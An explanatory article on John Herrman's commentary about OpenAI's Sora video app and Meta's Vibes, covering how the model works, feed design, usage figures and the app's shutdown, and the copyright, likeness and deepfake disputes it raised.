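# John Herrman on OpenAI's Sora app and feeds of AI-generated video

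## The Sora app and the columnist who wrote about it

John Herrman writes about technology and online platforms for *New York Magazine* and its news site, Intelligencer. In autumn 2025 he wrote about two new products that showed only AI-generated videos. One was Sora, a social video app from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The other was Vibes, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had launched a few days earlier. Each gave its users a feed, a stream of posts that software chooses and ranks. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and shut the app on 26 April. OpenAI may revive it, judging by the headline of The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

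### Herrman's beat

Herrman calls his usual subject "posts about posts", and he was writing about platforms long before they filled with AI-generated content. At BuzzFeed in 2012, he covered a campaign by Alexis Ohanian, a founder of the discussion site Reddit. In December 2015, he wrote in The Awl, a small web magazine, about the end of the long partnership between famous people and the media. He later moved to the New York Times, where he examined the pseudo-brands that sell on Amazon in *All Your Favorite Brands, From BSTOEM to ZGGCD* (2020). The New York radio station WNYC introduced him as a Times reporter in January 2021 and, by May 2024, as *New York* magazine's tech columnist.

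The Benton Institute, which follows communications policy, has collected several of Herrman's columns, including "What Was Donald Trump's Twitter?", "What Happens When Americans Join the Global Internet" (about TikTok), and "Is Your Phone the Reason You Feel Broke?" In the May 2024 interview with WNYC, he attributed TikTok's rise less to an all-powerful algorithm than to its users' willingness to engage. This suggests that he would probably ask what people were doing in a feed of generated video before asking how good the ranking was.

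AI entered the column in the same way, through what people were posting online. In September 2024 Herrman's print column, "Screen Time", ran *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad* (2024), about an anonymous X account that had promised the imminent arrival of human-level AI, and about the excitable crowd of fans, doomers and grifters who gather online to interpret such hints. In autumn 2025, when AI was producing the posts itself, Herrman wrote about Vibes and Sora as feeds and about the legal freedom that OpenAI sought for products of this kind.

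### How a sentence becomes a video

A text-to-video model is an AI system that produces a video clip from a written description, called a prompt. The New Zealand Listener introduced the first Sora model to its readers with a 12-second clip made from the prompt "An adorable kitten pirate riding a robot vacuum around the house." Sora is a diffusion model. Engineers train it by adding random noise to an enormous number of videos with descriptions attached, and adjusting the network until it can predict what the noise is hiding. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, using the prompt at each step to steer the result towards frames that fit the description. It works on the frames of a clip together, which helps keep details such as the kitten's hat consistent. Every new clip takes a lot of computing, an expense that an app avoids if it only stores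 and shows people's own footage.

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024, in example clips up to a minute long. Popular Science's *OpenAI’s Sora pushes us one mammoth step closer towards the AI abyss* complained that the clips came without a technical report or a working demonstration, and that news outlets got them early only by agreeing not to consult outside experts before the announcement. Sora was released to the public on 9 December, when Every's *Vibe Check* described it as "finally available".

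That first Sora was silent. Google's rival model, Veo 3, could generate sound from May 2025, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out on the day Sora 2 launched, so OpenAI was catching up on audio, but it made large claims for the model in other respects. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compares the 2024 model to GPT-1, an early language model that few people outside the field ever used, and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the generation behind the original ChatGPT. It gives the example of a missed basketball shot, where earlier models might teleport the ball into the hoop to satisfy the prompt, whereas in Sora 2 the ball bounces off the backboard. OpenAI cared about this because it saw video models as a route to simulating the physical world, and eventually to robots. The announcement presented the app as some fun to have along the way.

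### What a new user met

Sora launched on the iPhone in the United States and Canada only. Newcomers could download the app but needed an invitation to use it, which also gave them access to the website, sora.com. OpenAI said the invitations would make sure people joined with their friends. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, a sceptical post from the launch period, attributed them to the fashion for making new apps exciting. Both explanations may be true, and invitations also limit demand for computing, which OpenAI admitted was in short supply.

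The feature that set Sora apart was the cameo, which OpenAI's launch post now calls a "character". Users made one short recording in the app, scanning their face and speaking for a few seconds, and Sora could then put their face, body and voice into any scene, according to Olson's *OpenAI’s Sora Makes Brain Rot. It Could Be Huge* (2025). The recording also served as an identity check. At the launch, the presenters promised verification challenges to stop people from enrolling somebody else, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts Sora 2 AI video generator app with sound and self-insertion*. Willison guessed that the idea came from ChatGPT's image generator, which had signed up 100 million new users in a week that spring. He thought this was largely because people love pictures of themselves and their friends.

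Then the user decided who else could use the cameo. The technology writer Max Read wrote in *Can OpenAI build a social network?* that anyone he followed on the app, including Herrman, could generate a video of him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his likeness to all the app's users, who quickly made videos of him shoplifting computer chips from Target. The owner of a cameo could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete any video that included it, even drafts that other people had not posted. The rule for people who had recorded themselves was therefore opt-in, since others needed their permission first. For copyrighted characters, OpenAI began with a rule closer to opt-out, which left owners to object, and the disputes over permission began with that rule.

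Users could put as much or as little effort into a prompt as they liked. OpenAI showed clips made from prompts as short as "a guy does a backflip", and one of a dragon over a glacier made from a full-page prompt that specified the lens, the colour grading, the path of the camera and the sound of the animal's breath. Most people presumably wrote short prompts. Rothman (2025), in *I Tried the Hot New AI Video App*, a Wall Street Journal column, asked for a velvet painting of Jesus and Elvis at a bar. He also found that Sora rejected the words "Star Trek" but accepted "1960s vintage starship".

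The user then had to wait, a few minutes per clip in Rothman's case. This is an odd rhythm for a social app, because users could watch videos instantly, as on TikTok, but making one took long enough for them to go back to the feed.

Ordinary users of the Sora app could make a limited number of 10-second clips at 640 by 480 pixels. Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, could make unlimited 20-second clips in high definition, according to *OpenAI and Meta launch social video apps*. OpenAI described the free allowance as generous but made it subject to the computing available. It said its only plan for revenue at that point was to let people pay for extra videos when demand exceeded supply.

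The user could keep the clip or post it, and other users could remix a posted clip with their own prompt. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that downloaded videos carried a visible watermark and content credentials, data inside the file that record its origin in an AI tool. Pixel Envy's *‘Give Me a Single Reason Why Sora 2 Should Exist’* noted that the watermark, the word "Sora", moved around the margins of the picture. This was presumably to make it harder to crop out.

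In its first days, the Sora feed included videos of a fascist SpongeBob SquarePants, a dog driving a car, and Jesus playing Minecraft, according to NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025).

### What OpenAI promised about scrolling

OpenAI anticipated the obvious objection in its launch post, which listed "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and RL-sloptimized feeds" as worries. An Associated Press report used the phrase in its headline (O'Brien, 2025). Doomscrolling is continuing to scroll without enjoying it. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a reward. "Slop" is a disparaging word for AI material made cheaply and in bulk, with little value to those who see it. In a "sloptimized" feed, software would have learned which slop keeps people watching.

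The company answered that it was not optimising for time spent in the feed. By default, the feed would heavily favour people the user followed or interacted with, and videos that might inspire the user to make one. Users could also adjust the ranking by saying in ordinary language what they were in the mood for, and the app would periodically ask about their wellbeing and offer to change what they saw.

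OpenAI put a default cap on how many generated videos teenagers could see in the feed per day and set stricter permissions for their cameos. Parents could use ChatGPT's parental controls to turn off personalisation, manage continuous scrolling and restrict direct messages. Adults had the questions and the settings but no comparable cap.

The February 2026 version of OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* listed the signals that the ranking might use, including views, likes, comments and remixes, the author's follower count and past engagement, the user's rough location, and the user's ChatGPT history unless the user switched that off. Apart from the ChatGPT history, nearly all of these are signals that ordinary social feeds use. Sora's feed was supposed to differ in its target, since OpenAI wanted to predict what a user might "like to see and riff off of". But those are two different things,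 and OpenAI didn't say how much weight each received. A ranking based mostly on what users like to see would look a lot like TikTok's. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* was "deeply skeptical" of OpenAI's promises, and nothing in the published list would settle the matter for a sceptic.

In the launch principles that appeared on Product Hunt, a site where people present new products, OpenAI said that most users should be able to look back over six months and feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they could not, the company would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would discontinue the service. OpenAI discontinued Sora within seven months, but more because of money and computing than because of users' wellbeing.

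### Vibes

Meta's version, Vibes, was available inside the Meta AI app, the home of the company's chatbot, and on its own website. It showed an endless feed of short AI-generated videos, but users could not put themselves into them. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta’s new AI slop feed*, opened the app on a Saturday in October and saw a breakdancing mouse in a blue suit. The video had twelve comments, one of which was just "God", and a thousand likes.

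## Why Sora drew users and Vibes did not, and whether it lasted

Dorn could make little sense of the comments under the mouse video, and she asked whether a TikTok-style feed could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot. Herrman also discussed Vibes in his Intelligencer column "Sora and the Sloppy Future of AI" (October 2025), and thought Meta had rushed it. Vibes and Sora launched only a few days apart, which makes that plausible but doesn't prove that Meta was racing OpenAI.

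### Herrman's argument

Sora was an instant hit, and Herrman's view of generated video helps to explain why. He argued that a clip interests its maker and the maker's friends but looks like slop to anyone else. Vibes had no cameos, and its feed showed people clips by strangers. If Herrman is right, that feed looked like slop to nearly everyone and few people enjoyed it, though this is a small inference from his claim.

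He also remarked that many of the clips are unwatchable without the prompt. Read printed his prompts next to the results in his newsletter, including one for a video of Mike Isaac, a technology reporter at the New York Times, "tearfully admitting to two police detectives" that he gets all his ideas from Read's newsletter. The prompt is already funny, at least to people who know either man, and the video adds the pleasure of seeing a machine carry out a silly request exactly. Someone who saw the clip in a feed, without the prompt, would see a stranger crying in a police station about a newsletter.

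Herrman had a similar experience with Midjourney, which generates still images from prompts. When he used it in 2022, he was excited at first, then grew bored as the results became more competent and less strange. Perhaps this was because a strange picture surprises even the person who typed the prompt, while a competent one shows roughly what that person already had in mind. If so, the improvements OpenAI was proudest of in Sora 2 didn't protect against boredom, since a basketball that bounces off the backboard is more impressive but less funny than one that teleports into the hoop.

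Herrman expected a "hangover" after the excitement. His Bluesky posts from about 7 October include long excerpts, apparently from this column. If so, he made the forecast when the app was a week old and still gaining users.

### Siegler, Thompson and Read

Other writers who tried both apps in those weeks agreed that friends mattered, but some were much more hopeful. Siegler, in *Sora's Slop Hits Different*, had expected any social network for AI content to be a stream of cute pandas eating ice cream. He thought Meta had built more or less that, and that people stopped caring after five seconds of scrolling. Sora surprised him by making him laugh. Its videos either featured his connections or were simply funny, and he felt less intimidated about making his own.

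Siegler was an early investor in Vine, a defunct app for very short videos. He had hoped it would make ordinary people feel good enough at video to post, as Instagram's filters had done for photographs. Instead, some talented amateurs developed a new format for funny videos on Vine, and TikTok later brought the idea to a vast audience. Siegler saw Sora as another chance to realize his original hope by making everyone a TikTok creator.

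The disagreement with Herrman is over whether generated clips can make strangers laugh. If they can, Sora could grow as TikTok did, with a minority of gifted prompt-writers entertaining everyone else, and Siegler could imagine such people emerging. But if a clip mostly amuses the people who appear in it, Sora is more like a group chat with a feed attached.

The evidence from the first week is inconclusive. According to Read, videos of Jake Paul, a YouTuber and boxer who had let everyone on the app use his likeness, increasingly dominated the main feed. Very few viewers can have been his friends. Read's explanation was that some influencers occupy "friend-like spaces" in people's minds, so a familiar face may have some of the same appeal as a friend's. That would make the audience for a clip wider than Herrman's claim suggests, but it still wouldn't apply to the breakdancing mouse.

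Ben Thompson, who analyses technology companies in his newsletter Stratechery, at first disagreed with nearly everyone else. In *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he quoted his early verdict that Vibes was "genuinely compelling" and Sora "a parlor trick". He had relied on an old rule of thumb that 90% of an online service's users consume, 9% edit or share, and 1% create. He thought Meta was serving the 90%, OpenAI the 9%, and YouTube, with its AI tools for professionals, the 1%. Thompson counted himself among the consumers in this case. He found the dreamlike scenery on Vibes calming, partly because everything in the feed was artificial and he never had to work out whether a video was real.

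Then Thompson looked at the App Store charts and did what he called a "complete 180". People who loved Sora told him that they browsed the feed but were mainly drawn to making videos, which took up surprising amounts of their time. He decided that he had missed this because he writes and records for a living and has no urge to create left over when he picks up his phone. He also began to doubt the rule, wondering whether so few people create because it has been difficult, rather than because the other 99% don't want to.

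This rests on Thompson's theory that ideas travel in five stages: creation, substantiation (turning the idea into a finished thing), duplication, distribution and consumption. The printing press made duplication cheap, and the internet did the same for distribution. Substantiation remained the bottleneck, since a person with an idea for a film still had to be able to make it. Sora removed that bottleneck for short videos.

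Thompson and Herrman both think much of the fun is in making the clips, but they disagree about how long it stays fun. Thompson compared Sora to GarageBand, the music app that Steve Jobs predicted would absorb teenagers for countless hours, while Herrman compared it to Midjourney. With practice, a teenager can keep getting better at GarageBand for years, but it is much less clear that someone who has typed two hundred prompts enjoys the next one more. Dailey, a blogger who quoted Thompson's praise, thought even the word "creative" was a stretch.

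Thompson also argued that Instagram had left room for an app organised around friends. It used to show people what their friends posted, and now mostly shows them entertainment from anywhere, chosen by software. Apps built around friends had always had the problem that most people's friends don't post much of interest, and Sora gave those friends a way to make something worth watching. Read, less kindly, wrote that cameos had brought back the "simultaneous narcissism and sociality" that once defined social media. At launch, OpenAI had pitched cameos as a way to reinforce community while the big platforms moved away from it, and reported that testers overwhelmingly credited the feature with making the app fun.

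Another explanation for Sora's early success, offered by Read, was that OpenAI's loose guardrails let people make things they could not easily make elsewhere. If that freedom was a large part of the appeal, the appeal could disappear for reasons other than boredom.

### The hangover in figures

Sora topped Apple's App Store after four days and had a million downloads after five, according to Sherwood News. It reached a million faster than ChatGPT had, even though it was open only to invited users in two countries.

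The best monthly series comes from Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives its worldwide figures for the iPhone and Android versions together:

| Month | Downloads (millions) | Share of the November peak |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 | 16% |
| October 2025 | 2.5 | 78% |
| November 2025 | 3.2 | 100% |
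| December 2025 | 2.2 | 69% |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | 38% |

The September figure covers a single day, because the app launched on the 30th. Half a million downloads in a day would be remarkable for an invitation-only app, so the figure may include some October downloads.

The best-known statistic about Sora's decline also comes from this series. When OpenAI announced the closure, Axios wrote that downloads had fallen 45% by January, citing TechCrunch's report on Appfigures data. That figure compares January only with December. Downloads had fallen more than 60% from their November peak. By then the app had also dropped out of the top 100 on the US App Store, and consumer spending on it had fallen 32% in a month.

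Sora's downloads peaked in November, probably owing a good deal to the Android version, which came out after the iPhone app and reached people who had not been able to get Sora before. The peak is weak evidence against Herrman's forecast in early October that users would tire of the app, because download counts don't show whether people who already had Sora were getting bored with it.

Figures for daily users are harder to reconcile. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the app grew to about one million users, quickly fell to around 500,000 and never recovered. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the same account but specifies daily users. Yet Similarweb, which estimates traffic from outside, put daily users at 750,000 in December, according to Dailey, which is inconsistent with a quick and lasting fall to 500,000. The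 two counts may use different definitions of a user, or one may be wrong. Both show that the number fell.

Retention, the share of new users who still open an app a week or a month later, would test Herrman's argument most directly, but OpenAI did not publish it. Comparing Similarweb's figure of 750,000 daily users with the 8.4 million downloads Appfigures had counted by the end of December gives fewer than one daily user for every ten downloads. This is only a rough substitute for retention, since some people download an app more than once and many satisfied users skip days.

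The people who kept using Sora did not spend long on it. In early December, Sensor Tower, another firm that estimates app use, put the average at 13 minutes a day on Sora and 90 on TikTok, as Dailey also noted. Read had waited five to ten minutes for each video, so 13 minutes is about enough to make one or two and see what friends have posted. People spend longer on a feed they enjoy for its own sake. The low average fits Herrman's claim about outsiders rather well, and also what Thompson's readers told him about making videos, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Sora had become a new TikTok.

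In an article carried by Sherwood News, the web culture newsletter Garbage Day saw a pattern common to AI products, in which curiosity brings in a crowd, ordinary people get bored, and the power users and trolls remain. This closely matches the hangover Herrman had anticipated. Sora still averaged 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, the month OpenAI announced the app's closure, according to Sensor Tower data in Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026).

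### Did Vibes really fail?

The contrast between Sora and Vibes is less certain than commentators assumed in October 2025. Similarweb estimated that the Meta AI app had 2.7 million daily users on 17 October, up from about 775,000 four weeks earlier, according to TechCrunch's *Meta AI's app downloads and daily users spiked after launch of 'Vibes'*. New daily downloads rose from under 200,000 to 300,000. Tom's Guide's *Meta AI's mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users* gives the same user figures, but it isn't independent evidence because it relies on the same Similarweb analysis.

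The app that contained Vibes had 2.7 million daily users, well over twice as many as Sora at its peak. But the app also contained Meta's chatbot, and Similarweb counted the whole app. Dorn found that it opened straight into the video feed, so people who only wanted to ask the chatbot a question would have passed through Vibes first. Still, the app's daily users rose by about 1.9 million in the weeks around Vibes' launch. If even half of them came for the videos, Vibes had roughly as large a daily audience as Sora ever did. TechCrunch treated the new feed as one possible explanation for the surge. Another, which is a guess, is that people without an invitation to Sora tried its rival.

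A large audience for Vibes would count against Herrman and Siegler, since its feed had no cameos. It would also suggest that Thompson changed his mind too completely, and that many people do want to sit back and watch generated scenery. But mid-October was early, and Sora also seemed to be doing well then. Similarweb's October figures aren't enough for a fair test, which would compare the two feeds the following spring and count Vibes' viewers separately from the chatbot's users.

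### Other reasons to leave

Herrman predicted a fall in use, but the fall doesn't establish that people left for the reason he gave. OpenAI changed the product almost immediately. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to generate anything without hitting a content-violation error. Siegler had warned that the app would quickly lose momentum if copyright rules closed off every "fun" path, and that it was especially annoying to think of an idea and wait for the video, only for it to fail. The restrictions can't have put off many newcomers, because downloads kept rising into November. But they could easily have driven away people who joined in the permissive first week, and a quick halving of daily users would look the same whether the cause was boredom or frustration.

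Limits on generation may have mattered as well. Free users could make only about five videos a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. If people came to Sora to make videos, the cap would reduce their time in the app and might well drive away the most enthusiastic users. Spending fell by 32% in a month while downloads fell by 45%, which is weak evidence that the number of paying users fell a little more slowly than the number of new ones. This could mean that Sora suited people who were free of the limits, or only that the keenest users of any app leave last.

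Windows Report's *OpenAI's Sora AI Video App Sees Sharp Drop After Early Success* lists competition from Google and Meta among the possible causes of the decline, along with copyright limits and fading hype. By March the video generator Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, averaged 7.8 million monthly users to Sora's 4.7 million, according to Sensor Tower figures that Bloomberg published. If people had tired of generated video itself, Kling should have been suffering too. But many of Kling's users may have wanted footage for their own purposes, in which case they came for competent video and would hardly miss the strangeness.

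Sora's users did not rush to Kling when OpenAI announced that Sora would close. Kling's weekly users rose by 4% the following week, to 2.6 million. Sora was still running, so its users did not need to switch immediately.

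## Whose faces and characters the app could use

The content-violation errors that annoyed Sora's early users came from rules that OpenAI kept changing. At launch, living people had to give permission before anyone could put them in a video, and OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised measures to block public figures who had not recorded a cameo. The rule for copyrighted characters, such as SpongeBob, was looser. In the week before the launch, OpenAI began telling studios and talent agencies that these characters would be available unless their owners objected, according to Babu (2025), in *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out*.

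A studio that objected could not ask OpenAI to leave out everything it owned and had to send requests one by one, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. Probably few finished within a week. When the reporter for 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* opened the app, the first video showed Pikachu stealing Poké Balls from a pharmacy.

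A year earlier, OpenAI had met with people in Hollywood to interest studios in the first Sora. This time it held hardly any meetings, partly because it was desperate to avoid leaks, according to Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*.

### Herrman on OpenAI's legal demands

In another Intelligencer column that autumn, Herrman argued that the opt-out rule treated open questions about training data and fair use as settled.

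Fair use allows some copying without permission under American copyright law. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI has to copy videos to train its text-to-video model, and it insists that training on protected material is fair use. The model may then produce a clip with a recognisable Pikachu, and a court could easily find that the clip infringes even if it approves of the training. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, expected many of the cartoon clips to infringe, and said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was inviting "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

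An opt-out rule let OpenAI act as if it had won both arguments. Copyright normally requires anyone who uses a work to get permission or have a good defence. With Sora, owners who did nothing, perhaps because they had never heard of the app, were in the same position as if they had lost in court.

Herrman paired this with another OpenAI demand, legal confidentiality for conversations with chatbots. In June 2025, Altman had called for "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI chats should be as private*. The two demands are related in that Altman made the second during a copyright case. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for using its articles in training, and the plaintiffs wanted the company to keep users' chats as possible evidence. A privilege would protect users who confide in ChatGPT, many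 of whom surely need it, but it might also make OpenAI harder to sue.

So far the courts have offered little protection. In a 2026 case, Judge Jed Rakoff remarked that a defendant who put legal material into Anthropic's chatbot Claude had waived any privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple With Privilege Implications of AI*. He made this point in a footnote and had few facts before him on it, so other courts may disagree. The remark also concerned the existing privilege between lawyers and clients, while Altman wants a new one.

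Replying to a reader, Herrman argued that takedown rules fit AI output poorly because it resembles direct publication more than it resembles users' uploads. Those rules come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which shields sites that host other people's uploads from damages, provided that they remove infringing material when the owner complains and meet some other conditions. YouTube grew under these rules, and Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* called Sora's copyright troubles "early, and familiar" growing pains. But YouTube users upload finished videos, whereas OpenAI's own model makes Sora's videos on OpenAI's computers.

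OpenAI could answer that the user makes the copy by writing the prompt. In 2008, a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about Cablevision's remote video recorder, holding that the customer who pressed the button had made the copy. But Cablevision's customers got back the programme they chose, whereas someone who types "SpongeBob at a traffic stop" supplies only those five words, and the model generates the character, his voice and the police officer. Herrman seems to have the stronger argument, though no court had to decide the question for Sora.

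### OpenAI's case, and Disney's answer

OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, defended the company in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025), saying that it had consulted rights holders before and after the launch and that nobody could be sure in advance whether Sora would be big. Some lawyers suspected a publicity stunt. Chang denied it and said he would have gone about a stunt differently. Altman thought the characters' owners had something to gain. In *Sora update #1*, he described the videos as "interactive fan fiction" that many owners were excited about.

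A better argument for opting out than either man gave is that a useful product sometimes needs millions of works whose owners nobody can find. Google scanned library books on that basis, let objectors withdraw theirs, and won its fair-use case on appeal in 2015. The argument fits Sora less well. Google showed readers short snippets of the books and did not write new novels about the same characters, and SpongeBob's owner is easy to find.

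Disney replied more bluntly, telling OpenAI in a letter quoted by TheWrap that it was "not required to 'opt out'" to preserve its rights. This is the strongest objection to OpenAI's position because, however convenient the form was, offering owners a way to object doesn't change the law. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), the chairman of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, also said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility and not the studios'.

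### Three days later

OpenAI had already conceded before the association made its statement on 6 October. In a post on 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman promised owners control over their characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid all use. He also proposed sharing some revenue with owners who let people generate their characters.

Gizmodo's *You Can't Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI's Sora Anymore* described some users as "freaking out" over the restrictions, and TheWrap found one protest video in which Martin Luther King Jr. called for an end to them.

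The new filters missed some characters. After they took effect, TheWrap's reporter quickly generated a dancing Godzilla and a flight through a trench much like the Death Star's, with TIE Fighters in pursuit. Warner Bros. Discovery complained that characters from "Rick and Morty" were getting through. Altman had warned of such "edge cases", which are hard to avoid because a prompt can describe a character without naming it. Rothman's "1960s vintage starship" had worked in the same way.

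Few owners seem to have taken up Altman's offer at first. In mid-October the copyright lawyer Glenn Pudelka said early returns suggested "they are not opting in" (reproduced in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers*).

Yet the studios were gentler with OpenAI than with some other AI companies. Disney and Universal had already sued the image generator Midjourney over similar use of their characters. When ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched its video tool Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, the Motion Picture Association sent it a cease-and-desist letter, the first it had sent to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The association had responded to OpenAI with only a public statement. OpenAI's quick retreat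 may have helped, as may the studios' hope of doing business with it.

### The dead, and an actor who had not agreed

The launch rules left historical figures largely available. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. saying all sorts of things, and his daughter Bernice King objected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that OpenAI paused videos of him in mid-October after what the company and his estate called "disrespectful" depictions. Other clips showed the television painter Bob Ross making offensive remarks.

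OpenAI gave dead people less protection than living people. It said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting them, but that an estate or authorised representative could ask it to exclude someone, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Both this opt-out policy and OpenAI's decision to drop opt-out for cartoon characters came within three weeks of the launch.

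The free-speech point has some force, because films and satire about historical figures would suffer if every estate had a veto. The makers of *Selma*, the 2014 film about King, had to write substitute speeches because another studio held the film rights to the real ones. But a film-maker is responsible for each scene, while Sora's users could make King videos by the hundred. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, in a University of Miami law journal, argues that OpenAI left individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse that it could have prevented. A famous person's estate can perhaps do that, but the family of someone less famous may never see the video.

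Opt-in did not always work for the living either. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without agreeing to it. OpenAI strengthened its guardrails against copying a voice or likeness without express consent and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, a word that also appears in the 1998 takedown law. OpenAI had borrowed part of a system designed for other people's uploads. Herrman thought that system a poor fit, but here it at least served as a backup to the filters.

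United Talent Agency called the use of clients' work and likenesses without consent or pay "exploitation, not innovation", Michigan Public (2025) reported. OpenAI backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give Americans a federal right over digital replicas of themselves. The right would continue after death, with exceptions for uses such as documentaries and parody. OpenAI therefore formally supported a stricter rule for the dead than the one it had adopted.

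### Who could use the word "cameo"

Cameo, a company that sells personalised videos from celebrities, also sued OpenAI for trademark infringement in October 2025 over the name of the feature. Infringement depends on whether customers are likely to be confused, and a product that puts famous people into short videos is fairly similar to Cameo's own. Judge Eumi Lee temporarily barred OpenAI from using the word "cameo" in November, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporarily Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ in Sora IP Lawsuit* (2025). On 14 February 2026 she extended the ban until the case ends, after finding that Cameo would probably win, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026).

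OpenAI replied that nobody can claim "exclusive ownership over the word 'cameo'", according to Engadget's *Federal court rules that OpenAI must stop using the term 'Cameo'*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026) explains that OpenAI appealed, then dropped the appeal in April because it was closing Sora. The court orders are presumably why OpenAI's launch posts now say "characters", which is confusing because the app was also in a dispute over the character Pikachu.

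### The Disney licence

On 11 December 2025, about two months after its letter refusing to opt out, Disney agreed to license its characters to OpenAI. The three-year licence would let Sora's users make videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, and some of these videos would appear on the streaming service Disney+. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*, presented the deal as the end of a conflict between the two industries.

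The licence covered "animated, masked and creature characters" and excluded actors' likenesses and voices. Darth Vader could appear because he wears a mask, but Han Solo could appear only as a drawing because his face in the films is Harrison Ford's. OpenAI had distinguished between faces and characters at launch. The licence kept that distinction, but both now required permission.

The deal was unusual because the owner of the characters was investing in the company that wanted to use them. OpenAI was to pay for the licence in stock warrants instead of cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). For Herrman's argument, the existence of a licence matters more than how it was paid for. If studios will sell permission to put their characters in generated videos, it is harder for an AI company to say that unlicensed clips do not harm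 the studios' market, a factor judges weigh under fair use. Few illustrators could hope for similar terms, however.

The agreement never got the final contracts and board approval it still needed. On the evening of Monday 23 March 2026, teams from OpenAI and Disney met to work on a Sora project. Half an hour after the meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora, according to Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* (2026), which quoted one source calling it "a big rug-pull". *The Deal That Wasn't*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says instead that Disney reportedly had as little as 30 minutes' notice of the public announcement, which came on Tuesday. By Reuters' account, Disney would have had most of a day. No money had changed hands, so the planned $1 billion investment lapsed.

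### Fakes outside the app

A video can deceive viewers even if everyone in it has consented to appear. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, published at launch, listed both "misleading generations" and the use of people's likenesses without consent as risks. The company barred users from uploading videos and restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people. It also had internal search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora, but viewers could not use them.

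Journalists who tested Sora in its first weeks got convincing footage of crimes, street attacks and election fraud that had never happened. In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims and got videos for 16 of them. The test is useful evidence about OpenAI's filters, but it didn't measure how many people would have believed the videos.

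When The Washington Post uploaded a Sora clip with its content credentials to eight social platforms, only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. Thompson had found Vibes restful because he knew that everything in it was fake, but that comfort disappears once people download AI-generated clips and post them among real ones.

If convincing fakes are common, people may also stop believing genuine footage, and someone filmed doing wrong can claim that the video is AI-generated. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend" years before Sora existed.

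The complaint that generated clips can deceive people is separate from Herrman's claim that they look like slop to outsiders, which is about whether they are worth watching. A dull, badly framed clip of a ballot box can still deceive people, and its dullness may make it more believable. Loose guardrails were part of the app's appeal for Read, and his video of Mike Isaac confessing to detectives was a joke between people who had agreed to it. The same freedom alarmed people who study online abuse. Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, who used to work on trust and safety at TikTok, told NPR that it was as if deepfakes had acquired a publicist and a distribution deal. In November 2025 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2, partly because it feared for democracy if people could no longer trust what they saw.

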